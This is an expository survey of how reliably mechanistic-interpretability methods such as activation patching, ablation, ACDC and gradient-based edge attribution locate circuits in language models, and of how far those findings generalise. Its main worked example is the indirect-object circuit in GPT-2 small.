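# How Reliable Circuit Localisation Is, and How Far Mechanistic Findings Generalise

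## Circuits in a neural network and how they are located

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's components and connections that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Researchers look for circuits as part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained network computes its outputs by examining and altering its internal workings. Developers design the training procedure but not these workings, which form as training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network performs well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) compares the task to reverse-engineering an engine or a piece of software, in which researchers break the object into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it.

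Localisation means finding which parts of a neural network matter for a given behaviour. Most of what researchers know about its reliability comes from studying small and medium language models (roughly 70 million to 8 billion parameters) on a few short tasks.

### The transformer as a graph

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. The stream at first encodes only the token and its place in the text. It then passes through a series of layers, each with several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block.

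An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, and collects information mostly from those with high weights; researchers say that the head "attends" to them. An MLP block transforms the contents of each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks, the components of the network, both read from the residual stream and add their results back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this out as a sum. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream after any layer equals

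initial encoding + outputs of all attention heads so far + outputs of all MLP blocks so far.

Since each component only adds to the stream, whatever an early component writes remains available to every later one. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each writer to each later reader. A circuit is a small part of this graph. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,324 edges in the 70-million-parameter member of Pythia, a family of open research models, and 80,581 in the 410-million-parameter member. The one-billion-parameter Pythia has only 10,009, because it has fewer layers and fewer heads per layer than the 410-million-parameter model.

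Heads and MLP blocks are convenient units, but nothing in training requires each one to have a single function. Sharkey and colleagues point out that individual heads, like individual neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. Some researchers therefore build circuits from learned features, which are patterns of activity extracted with a second model. Most of the work on reliability still uses heads and MLP blocks.

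### The indirect object task

The best-known circuit concerns sentences like this one:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject and appears twice. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose this task, called indirect object identification, partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one left. They wrote 15 sentence templates with slots for names, places and objects, and filled the slots at random. They studied GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters and 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

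The logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", measures how well the model does. It is positive when the model gives the right name the higher probability. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general tendency to predict a name, cancels out. Over more than 100,000 sentences, the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

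### Activation patching

The standard way to find out which components produce this preference is activation patching. Researchers replace an internal activation (the numbers that a component outputs) during one run with its value from another run and see how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the technique as three runs.

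1. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence, and the researcher stores the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes an altered sentence with a different right answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which calls for "John".
3. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored value from the clean run. Everything downstream then proceeds as usual.

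If the output moves back towards "Mary", the patched component carried information that matters for the choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run. The patch has recovered 3 of the 6 points between the clean and corrupted runs, a normalised effect of 0.5. A value of 1 would mean full recovery, and 0 none. The researcher repeats the patched run for every component of interest, 144 times for the heads of GPT-2 small, and averages over many sentence pairs. The researcher can also patch corrupted activations into the clean run, and the two directions can pick out different components.

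Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes several ways to corrupt the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes both the answer and its position, because the correct name is now the second of the pair. If the opening also becomes "When John and Mary", the answer still changes but stays in first position, so patching no longer detects components that track only position. Using three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", removes the repetition that the model's whole procedure depends on, so patching can reveal far more of the components involved. None of these changes would reveal a component that only registers that a name should come next, because that is true of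 every version.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Patching attention heads one at a time finds only part of the circuit. When Zhang and Nanda did this with the corruption above, using the logit difference as their metric, they detected only one of the three heads that write the answer most directly. Wang and colleagues had used path patching, a finer method that changes only what one component sends to a chosen receiver and holds the other heads fixed. They took their replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names.

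The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. They first looked for attention heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. At each step they also examined where the new heads attend and ran further experiments on what those heads write. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Heads are usually labelled by layer and then head number, counting from zero, so 9.6 means layer 9, head 6.

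| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the sentence, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
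| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over much of the work if the name movers are disabled |

The evidence for these roles varies in strength. It is good for the three name movers. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, each head placed that name among its five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They also tested whether the S-inhibition heads pass on which name to avoid ("John") or which position to avoid (wherever "John" first appeared), by patching in activations that reversed one signal, the other, or both. Reversing both took the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the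 model now preferred the wrong name about as strongly as it had preferred the right one. Position accounted for more than twice as much of the effect as the name. For the duplicate token and induction heads, however, the paper lists checks that the researchers did not have time to run.

The researchers tested the whole circuit mainly by running it alone. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average value, which is one kind of ablation (removing a component's information). The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

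That figure applies only to attention heads, because the MLP blocks stayed intact throughout. Removing any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together left the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes how the heads route information about names, but the paper doesn't explain what the MLP blocks contribute. Disabling all three name movers at once unexpectedly lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. A researcher who ran only that experiment would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

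### Other stock tasks

A few other tasks recur in this literature. In subject-verb agreement, the model must choose the verb form that fits the subject, often with a noun of the opposite number in between ("The keys near the cabinet" calls for "are"). In the greater-than task, a sentence gives the year something began, such as 1732, and the model must complete the end year so that it is later than the start year. In entity binding, the model must match objects to their containers, so "The coin is in box A, the ring is in box B. Box A contains the" should continue with "coin". In sequence copying, a string of tokens such as A B C D appears early in the prompt, and when A B C appears again, the model must produce D.

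All of these suit patching because the prompt is short, a corrupted version of it is easy to construct, and the answer is usually a single token. But they are a narrow sample of what language models do. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods trace the computation behind one token, and that behaviour spanning many tokens remains hard to analyse.

### The stages of localisation

Wang and colleagues did much of their work by hand. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues (2023) argued that such studies share a workflow, and they automated its patching experiments. A localisation method of this kind takes a model and a set of prompts and returns a circuit. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) describe the procedure that many recent methods follow, which has six stages.

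1. Choose the prompts. "Indirect object identification" is a human description, and for the method the task is simply whatever the dataset contains. Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts to find each circuit and kept 200 more for testing.
2. Intervene on the edges by patching or ablating them, or estimate mathematically what would happen if one did.
3. Give each edge an attribution score, a number that estimates how much it contributes to the measured behaviour on a given prompt.
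4. Average each edge's scores over all the prompts.
5. Apply a cut-off. One common rule keeps the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target level of performance, generally at least 80% of the full model's. Another keeps a fixed share, such as the top 5%.
6. Evaluate the circuit on the held-out prompts, with everything outside it ablated.

Methods differ mainly in the middle stages. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, merges several of these stages. It moves backwards from the output, patches one edge at a time, and deletes the edge if the output changes by less than a threshold. This is slow on a graph with tens of thousands of edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time for a study that produced 75 circuits with ACDC. Faster methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, and can approximate the scores of all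 edges for a pair of prompts from two forward runs and one backward pass.

In the final stage, researchers usually measure faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. The 87% for the indirect object circuit is a faithfulness score, though researchers calculate faithfulness in more than one way.

Researchers often compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of edges found in either. It runs from 0 for circuits with no shared edges to 1 for identical circuits. For example, if two circuits of 100 edges share 72, they contain 100 + 100 − 72 = 128 different edges, so their overlap is 72/128, or 0.56. This is lower than the 72% of edges that each circuit shares with the other, because every unshared edge adds to the denominator. An overlap of 0.56 is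 far above chance, since two random selections of 5% of a large model's edges would overlap by only about 0.03. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated an extraction on fresh prompts of the same kind, the average overlap was 0.80 in the smallest of their five Pythia models and 0.39 in the largest.

### Two separate questions

A published circuit raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the method correctly identified what happens inside the model on the prompts studied. Errors can enter at any of the six stages, for example through a corrupted prompt that hides relevant components or an arbitrary cut-off. The second is whether the finding holds on other prompts or in other models.

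Generalisation is first a question of whether a finding holds for other prompts to the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result applies only to the distribution of prompts used to produce it. A circuit found with 15 templates is evidence about those templates, and the claim that it extends to all sentences with an indirect object is a further hypothesis.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance as one network with a particular architecture, initial weights and training data. GPT-2 small, as OpenAI released it, is one model instance. Training the same architecture on the same text from a different random seed would produce another, because the initial weights would differ. A model class is a stated set of instances, such as all seeds of one architecture or all models of one family.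 Trott's experiments used a modest class of nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes.

A list of heads cannot carry over directly from one instance of a model to another. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so, as Trott observes, nothing intrinsic to the architecture would make the same slot do the same job in a second network. A more abstract claim might carry over, for instance that a few late heads copy the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, and again found a small set of heads that directly influenced the logits. Unlike the name movers in GPT-2 small, however, not all of these heads attended to the two names.

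Whether a circuit has been located correctly and whether it generalises to other models are separate questions. The 2022 circuit could be an accurate account of GPT-2 small and exist in no other model. A localisation method with a consistent bias could also return similar but incorrect circuits in many models.

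## How the choice of intervention can mislead

To remove a component from a transformer, researchers have to replace its output with something, even if only zeros, because later components still read from the residual stream. The result depends on the replacement, on whether the researcher disrupts a working run or repairs a corrupted one, and on how the rest of the network changes in response.

Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of such choices in 2023, and Heimersheim and Nanda published a practical guide in 2024. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same procedure. These choices also change a finished circuit's score.

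### Zero, mean and resample ablation

| Ablation | What replaces the component's output | What a drop in performance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | The model needs some part of the output, perhaps a part that never varies |
| Mean | The average output over a reference set of prompts | The model needs information that varies across that set |
| Resample | The output on another prompt | The model needs information that differs between the two prompts |

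Zero ablation is the simplest intervention, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. Suppose a component outputs a number between 9 and 11 on every prompt. Later components may depend on a constant of about 10, and zeroing the output removes that constant as well as the small variation that carries information. Wang and colleagues suspected this problem when zero ablation gave them noisy results on GPT-2 small, so they switched to replacing outputs with their averages.

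An average keeps whatever is constant across the reference set, so the choice of set matters. One name occurs twice in every sentence of the indirect object task, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved this repetition, which is part of what the model uses to find the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also averaged within each template, so that each position always had the same grammatical role.

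Even an average can be a value that the network never produces. If a component outputs −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, its average is about 0, which matches neither. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* cites this kind of concern as a reason to use resampling, which only uses values that the component actually takes. But resampling can also insert new information. Replacing an activation from a sentence about Mary and John with one from a sentence about Alice and Bob removes information about the first pair and may add information about the second, so a drop in performance can reflect either change.

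Resampling does not guarantee a normal internal state either. Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that an ablated network may hold a combination of activations that no input could produce. Each activation may be ordinary by itself, but training has not prepared the model for the combination.

### Twelve neurons that seem to matter

In one small study, zeroing and resampling led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options labelled A and B. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons from two MLP blocks, mainly by how much zeroing each one hurt the answer. Yavuz measured the margin, the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the other letter.

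Zeroing the 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The effects of zeroing each neuron separately added up to almost exactly the effect of zeroing them all together. The neurons were selected on the first ten questions, and zeroing them also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new ones. By the usual standards, this looks like a good localisation result.

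Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values on other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed, because the neurons behave almost identically on all of these questions. Each neuron's activation typically had a magnitude of about 2.5 and differed by only 0.12 from its average on the other questions. The model depends on this steady signal, but there is no sign that the signal carries information about any particular capital. A researcher who ran only the zero ablation and the random control could easily have called these "capital city neurons".

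The experiment covers one small model and 20 questions, with one random group per question, and intervenes only at the last token of the prompt, so it cannot show how often zero ablation misleads in this way. Resampling does not always make an effect disappear. In one of the models in Yavuz's second study, which used questions that require two facts, replacing neurons' values with values from other questions did about as much damage as setting them to zero. The study also found that some non-overlapping groups of neurons could each change the answer by themselves. Resampling is still an easy check to add to a random control.

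### Noise instead of a second prompt

Some studies make the corrupted run by adding random noise to the initial encodings of key words, such as "Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in". This is convenient because it doesn't require a matching prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with swapping in a similar phrase, such as "The Colosseum".

Zhang and Nanda first tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. Earlier work with noise had located this ability in MLP blocks in the early-to-middle layers. When they restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time, they found the expected peak around layer 16 with noise, but barely any peak with swapped phrases. Across different window sizes, the peaks with noise were two to five times as high as those with swapping. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swapping produced the more concentrated result.

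Results on the indirect object circuit suggest a cause. On ordinary sentences, the name mover heads give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the correct answer, and the heads' attention changes to match, so the mechanism still works as usual. If noise replaces the second "John", the attention splits almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers. This recovered the whole logit difference in the swapped sentences but only about half of it in the noisy ones.

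Noise even reversed the apparent role of head 0.10, which helps the model by signalling that a name has occurred before but appeared to harm performance when noise was added. The head is in the first layer, where it receives the noisy encodings directly, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, but they recommend swapping words wherever a suitable match exists. Results also depend on the strength of the noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the model can still give the right answer with slightly less noise than the original factual recall study used. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) found that the circuit itself changes with noise strength.

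The results of swapping words can depend on which words researchers swap. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they altered the second "John". When they altered "Mary" and the first "John" instead, almost every variant of the method detected all three name movers.

### Corrupting one part or restoring it

Patching can run in two directions. Heimersheim and Nanda call copying corrupted activations into a clean run "noising", and copying clean activations into a corrupted run "denoising". Noising need not involve random noise. The two methods can give opposite results, even though they seem symmetrical.

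In a simple example, two components, A and B, both feed a third, C, which produces the answer. In the clean run A and B both carry the right information, and in the corrupted run neither does. If C needs a signal from only one of them, corrupting either one alone in the clean run has no effect, because the other still supplies the signal. But restoring either one in the corrupted run brings the answer back completely. If C needs both, corrupting either one in the clean run destroys the answer, and restoring only one in the corrupted run has no effect, because the other is still corrupted.

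| Experiment | Either A or B is enough | Both A and B are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A in the clean run | Answer survives | Answer lost |
| Restore A in the corrupted run | Answer returns | Answer still missing |

Corrupting a component tests whether it is necessary while everything else works, and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient while everything else is corrupted. Neither property implies the other. Corrupting components only one at a time will miss both members of a redundant pair, while restoring them only one at a time will miss both members of a pair that must work together.

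Automated searches can have the same problem. ACDC tests edges one at a time, so if two edges were redundant with each other, it would delete whichever it tested first and keep the other, which would by then be essential. The resulting circuit would work but would include only half of the mechanism, and testing in the opposite order would give the other half.

Restoring a component can also mislead because a late component's clean activation already reflects the earlier computation that produced it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron raises the logit for "Prize" when it detects the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, even though the head is still corrupted. The neuron is sufficient only in the sense that its output contains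 everything needed from that point on. Corrupting components one at a time would reveal the head as well.

Components in real models usually have graded rather than all-or-nothing effects, but they do interact. Zhang and Nanda restored three, five or ten neighbouring MLP blocks together in GPT-2 XL, and the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the peak obtained by summing the effects of restoring each block alone. Part of the effect may depend on the blocks acting together, although this test corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, which does not rise in proportion to the logits.

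### Self-repair

In the redundant pair, B carries its signal all along. In real models, later components also change what they do when an earlier one fails, which researchers call self-repair. An early example was the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, which made up for nearly all of the name movers' loss. In the intact model, four of the eight backup heads already closely resembled name movers, two attended to both names equally, and two favoured the subject.

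Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible. This training technique randomly switches off parts of a network, which could teach the rest to cope with failures. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that self-repair does not require dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts to study a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that had been trained without it.

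The researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds directly to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let the change affect all later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would have expected it to be at least as large, because ablation may also disrupt later computation that depends on the layer.

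Two reactions accounted for much of this. When one attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks that normally reduce the preferred answer's logit also reduced it by less. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that directly adds 2 points to the logit would seem to add only 0.6.

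In the second reaction, a later component stops counteracting the ablated one, which can happen without any backup. Suppose one component adds 1 point to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The component's importance is 1 if the researcher wants to measure what it writes, and 0.3 if they want to measure its net effect.

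Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to general text. They defined self-repair as the gap between a head's lost direct effect and the fall in the correct token's logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair for many later-layer heads across several model families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, the rest of the model might barely compensate on one token and overcompensate on another, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

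Part of the effect turned out to be a side effect of arithmetic. Before a model calculates its logits, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a number that reflects its overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. If r is the old divisor over the new one, then for a head with nothing but this step after it

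change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's direct effect.

If the original logit is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and normalisation scales up what remains after the head is removed by 2% (r = 1.02), the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The rescaling therefore hides 38% of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers, though they regard the figure as a rough indication.

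Zero ablation can again distort the results most. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where it contributed most, the remaining residual stream grew in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing another head, in the last layer, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping. No later component could have compensated, so normalisation must have been the cause. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation fixed during the experiment, or using path patching.

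Circuit finding can still work despite self-repair, because it requires only a decision on whether each component belongs, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. As Rushing and Nanda argue, a component with a large effect will still stand out after it loses part of its apparent importance. Self-repair is a bigger problem for borderline components and for narrow tasks where other components compensate almost completely. The indirect object task, the field's standard test case, is one of these.

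More recent work suggests that later layers counteract earlier ones even without an intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the contribution could make the next layer write in the same direction as the removed contribution, although ordinary self-repair may explain that result.

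In these models, ablating a layer also changes the correction that later layers would have made, so the ablation's total effect can differ greatly from the layer's direct contribution. GPT-2 was one of the two model families that did not show this pattern, so experience with GPT-2 small may be a poor guide to how newer models respond to ablation.

### Patching part of an activation

The interventions described so far replace a component's whole output, but a component may carry several kinds of information at once. To isolate one kind, researchers can patch a subspace, changing the activation only along certain directions. With a single direction, they measure how far each of two prompts' activations extends along it and replace one value with the other. Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that subspace patching can produce a convincing effect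 through a route that the model does not normally use.

Consider an activation made up of three numbers:

- The first tracks the feature of interest, but nothing later in the network reads it.
- The second strongly affects the output but stays at 0 on all normal prompts. It is a dormant pathway.
- The third tracks the feature and drives the output, so it is the real mechanism.

Suppose the output is twice the second number in the activation plus the third. Prompt P gives the activation (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Prompt Q gives (−1, 0, −1) and an output of −1. Copying the first number from P to Q doesn't change the output, because the output doesn't depend on that number. Copying the second doesn't change it either, because the second number is 0 for both prompts.

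If the researcher now patches along the direction halfway between the first and second numbers, the result is misleading. P and Q differ along this direction only because of the first number, but the patch spreads that difference equally over both numbers and turns Q's activation into (0, 1, −1). The output becomes 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, the same as for P. The patch produced this output by activating the dormant pathway and never touched the real mechanism, but it looks as if the researcher has found where the model stores the feature.

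Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect could easily select such a combination. In the indirect object task, Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction inside an MLP block of GPT-2 small changed the model's answers, although patching the whole block did little. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, most of the effect disappeared. A direction they found in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test.

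In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed Makelov and colleagues' conclusion. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, so a test for such illusions could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions, rather than to subspace patching in general.

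The reply does not change the mathematical fact that a patch can affect the output through a pathway that is inactive on normal prompts. Researchers still disagree about how often this happens and whether it disqualifies an explanation. A direction is more convincing if patching the whole component also has an effect, and if the direction still works after removing the part that later layers don't read. But a failed test is not conclusive, because patching a whole component can have no effect when two signals inside it cancel out or another component compensates.

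### Choosing the least harmful replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, proposed a way to avoid using an arbitrary replacement value in ablation. Ablation deletes information that the model needs, but it can also feed later components a misleading signal, which they call spoofing. A measure of a component's importance should capture the effect of the deletion with as little spoofing as possible.

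Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with a single constant for every prompt, chosen to minimise the model's average error on the task. The remaining increase in error is the component's importance. Because zero and the component's average output are also constants, optimal ablation never assigns a component more importance than zero or mean ablation does. It also never assigns more than resampling from randomly chosen, unrelated prompts, because the average error over many replacement values cannot be lower than the error with the best single value. This guarantee does not cover matched pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, because there the replacement depends on the input.

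Li and Janson reported that the method improved circuit discovery and helped to locate factual recall. But researchers have to fit a new constant for each component or set of components, and the result depends on the prompts and on how they measure error. The best constant may be a value that the component never produces. It may also help with the task, for instance by favouring an answer that is common in the dataset, which would make the component seem less important than it is.

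Optimal ablation also does not prevent self-repair, since later components can still react to the change. Researchers must also still decide what they mean by importance. The 12 neurons in Yavuz's first study would probably score close to zero, because a constant can replace them almost perfectly. That is the right result for someone looking for neurons that carry information about capital cities, but it would not show that the model needs the constant signal to answer well.

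## How scoring, averaging and cut-offs change the circuit found

Once a researcher has chosen how to ablate an edge, the localisation method must turn thousands of separate effects into one circuit. Each edge is either included or excluded, so a tiny difference in score can put one edge in the circuit and leave another out.

### How ACDC prunes a network

ACDC, the edge-by-edge pruning algorithm, measures changes in the output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The researcher supplies the prompts, their corrupted partners and a threshold, τ, and ACDC then runs the loop described in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

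1. Start with the full graph, at the output.
2. Take one edge leading into the current component and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the output now diverges from the full model's output.
4. If the divergence has grown by less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Move to the next edge, then to earlier components, until the loop reaches the input.

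ACDC keeps deleted edges corrupted during all later tests, so each result depends on which edges it has already removed, as in the earlier case of two redundant edges. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models (2024)* reports that the order in which ACDC visits the edges into a component (reversed, random or by index) significantly affects how well it identifies circuits.

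ACDC's threshold limits how much each deletion can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.0016 for the 70-million-parameter Pythia. ACDC deleted 888 of the 1,324 edges, and the remaining circuit had a divergence of 0.24, about 150 times the threshold.

No value of the threshold τ is inherently correct. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 values between 0.01 and 0.000001 and discarded any that another value beat on both circuit size and divergence. They then filtered the rest by performance and expected size, and a person chose from those left. In the 410-million-parameter model, the chosen value gave a circuit of 3,444 edges, while the next higher value gave 2,073 and the next lower gave 5,949. Even if the 5,949-edge circuit contained every edge of the 2,073-edge one, their Jaccard overlap would be only 0.35. Their conclusions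 about how circuits transfer between common and rare words held at all three thresholds, but a published list of edges would have depended heavily on which threshold was chosen.

### Estimating scores from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids testing every edge separately. It multiplies the gradient, or the metric's sensitivity to a small change in an activation, by the whole distance between the activation's corrupted and clean values:

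EAP score = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient.

An activation is a list of numbers, so the method does this for each number and adds the results. The estimate is exact if the gradient stays the same over the whole distance, but in a neural network it usually changes.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore samples the gradient at several points. In its most common form, it blends the initial encodings of the two prompts in small steps, from fully corrupted to fully clean, and averages the gradient over the steps:

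EAP-IG score = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × average gradient.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, proposed a further refinement called conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. It follows the same path, but multiplies each gradient by the distance that the activation actually moves during that step:

conductance = sum over all steps of (gradient × change in activation during the step).

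A small example shows how these methods differ. Suppose the metric is M = max(a − 1, 0), so an activation a has no effect until it exceeds 1. Let a = 3t² as the input moves from corrupted (t = 0) to clean (t = 1). The activation then rises from 0 to 3 and the metric from 0 to 2.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Metric at a = 3 minus metric at a = 0 | 2 |
| EAP, gradient at the corrupted input | 3 × 0 | 0 |
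| EAP, gradient at the clean input | 3 × 1 | 3 |
| EAP-IG over inputs | 3 × 0.423 | 1.27 |
| Conductance | Gradient of 1 while a rises from 1 to 3 | 2 |

EAP either misses the component or overrates it, depending on the choice of endpoint, and both choices appear in the literature. EAP-IG comes closer but still underrates the component, because the activation a changes slowly at first and quickly later. It passes 1 when t is about 0.58, so the gradient is 1 for the last 42% of the path, but a covers two-thirds of its total distance in that stretch. EAP-IG counts the 42%, while conductance counts the two-thirds.

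These figures assume infinitely small steps. With ten steps, as in Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments with EAP-IG, the example gives 1.2 for EAP-IG and 1.92 for conductance. Wu and colleagues used 200 steps.

Poor estimates of patching effects can still rank edges in roughly the right order. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, on a task that involved completing code documentation, in which EAP scores explained only about 27% of the variation in patching effects. EAP still recovered known circuits better than ACDC did.

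### High-scoring edges that don't form a working circuit

Gradient-based methods usually score each edge separately and keep the highest-scoring ones. This can produce disconnected fragments, because a late edge may score highly but carry no useful information once the edges that feed it have been cut.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC and EAP-IG on sequence copying. For each of their 75 ACDC circuits, they built an EAP-IG circuit from the same number of top-ranked edges. In the four larger Pythia models, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79–99%. EAP-IG needed three to five times as many edges to reach half of the model's accuracy. The average overlap between the two methods' edges ranged from 0.28 to 0.60 across models and was generally lower in larger ones.

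The comparison favoured ACDC in some respects. ACDC chose its edges with the rest of its circuit in place, using the same kind of ablation as the final evaluation, while the researchers took the top-ranked EAP-IG edges without checking that they connected. Some versions of EAP-IG remove dead ends as they build the circuit. EAP-IG also had the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark covering several tasks and models. The result is strong evidence against simply taking the top-ranked edges on this task, but it does not establish that ACDC is better in general.

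### How much scores vary between prompts

Méloux and colleagues looked for the source of unstable circuits in the scores. They first measured the exact effect of patching every edge in GPT-2 small, prompt by prompt, on indirect object identification and the greater-than task. With 32,491 edges and about two runs per edge for each prompt, even 100 prompts would require about 6.5 million runs, so they did not repeat this in larger models.

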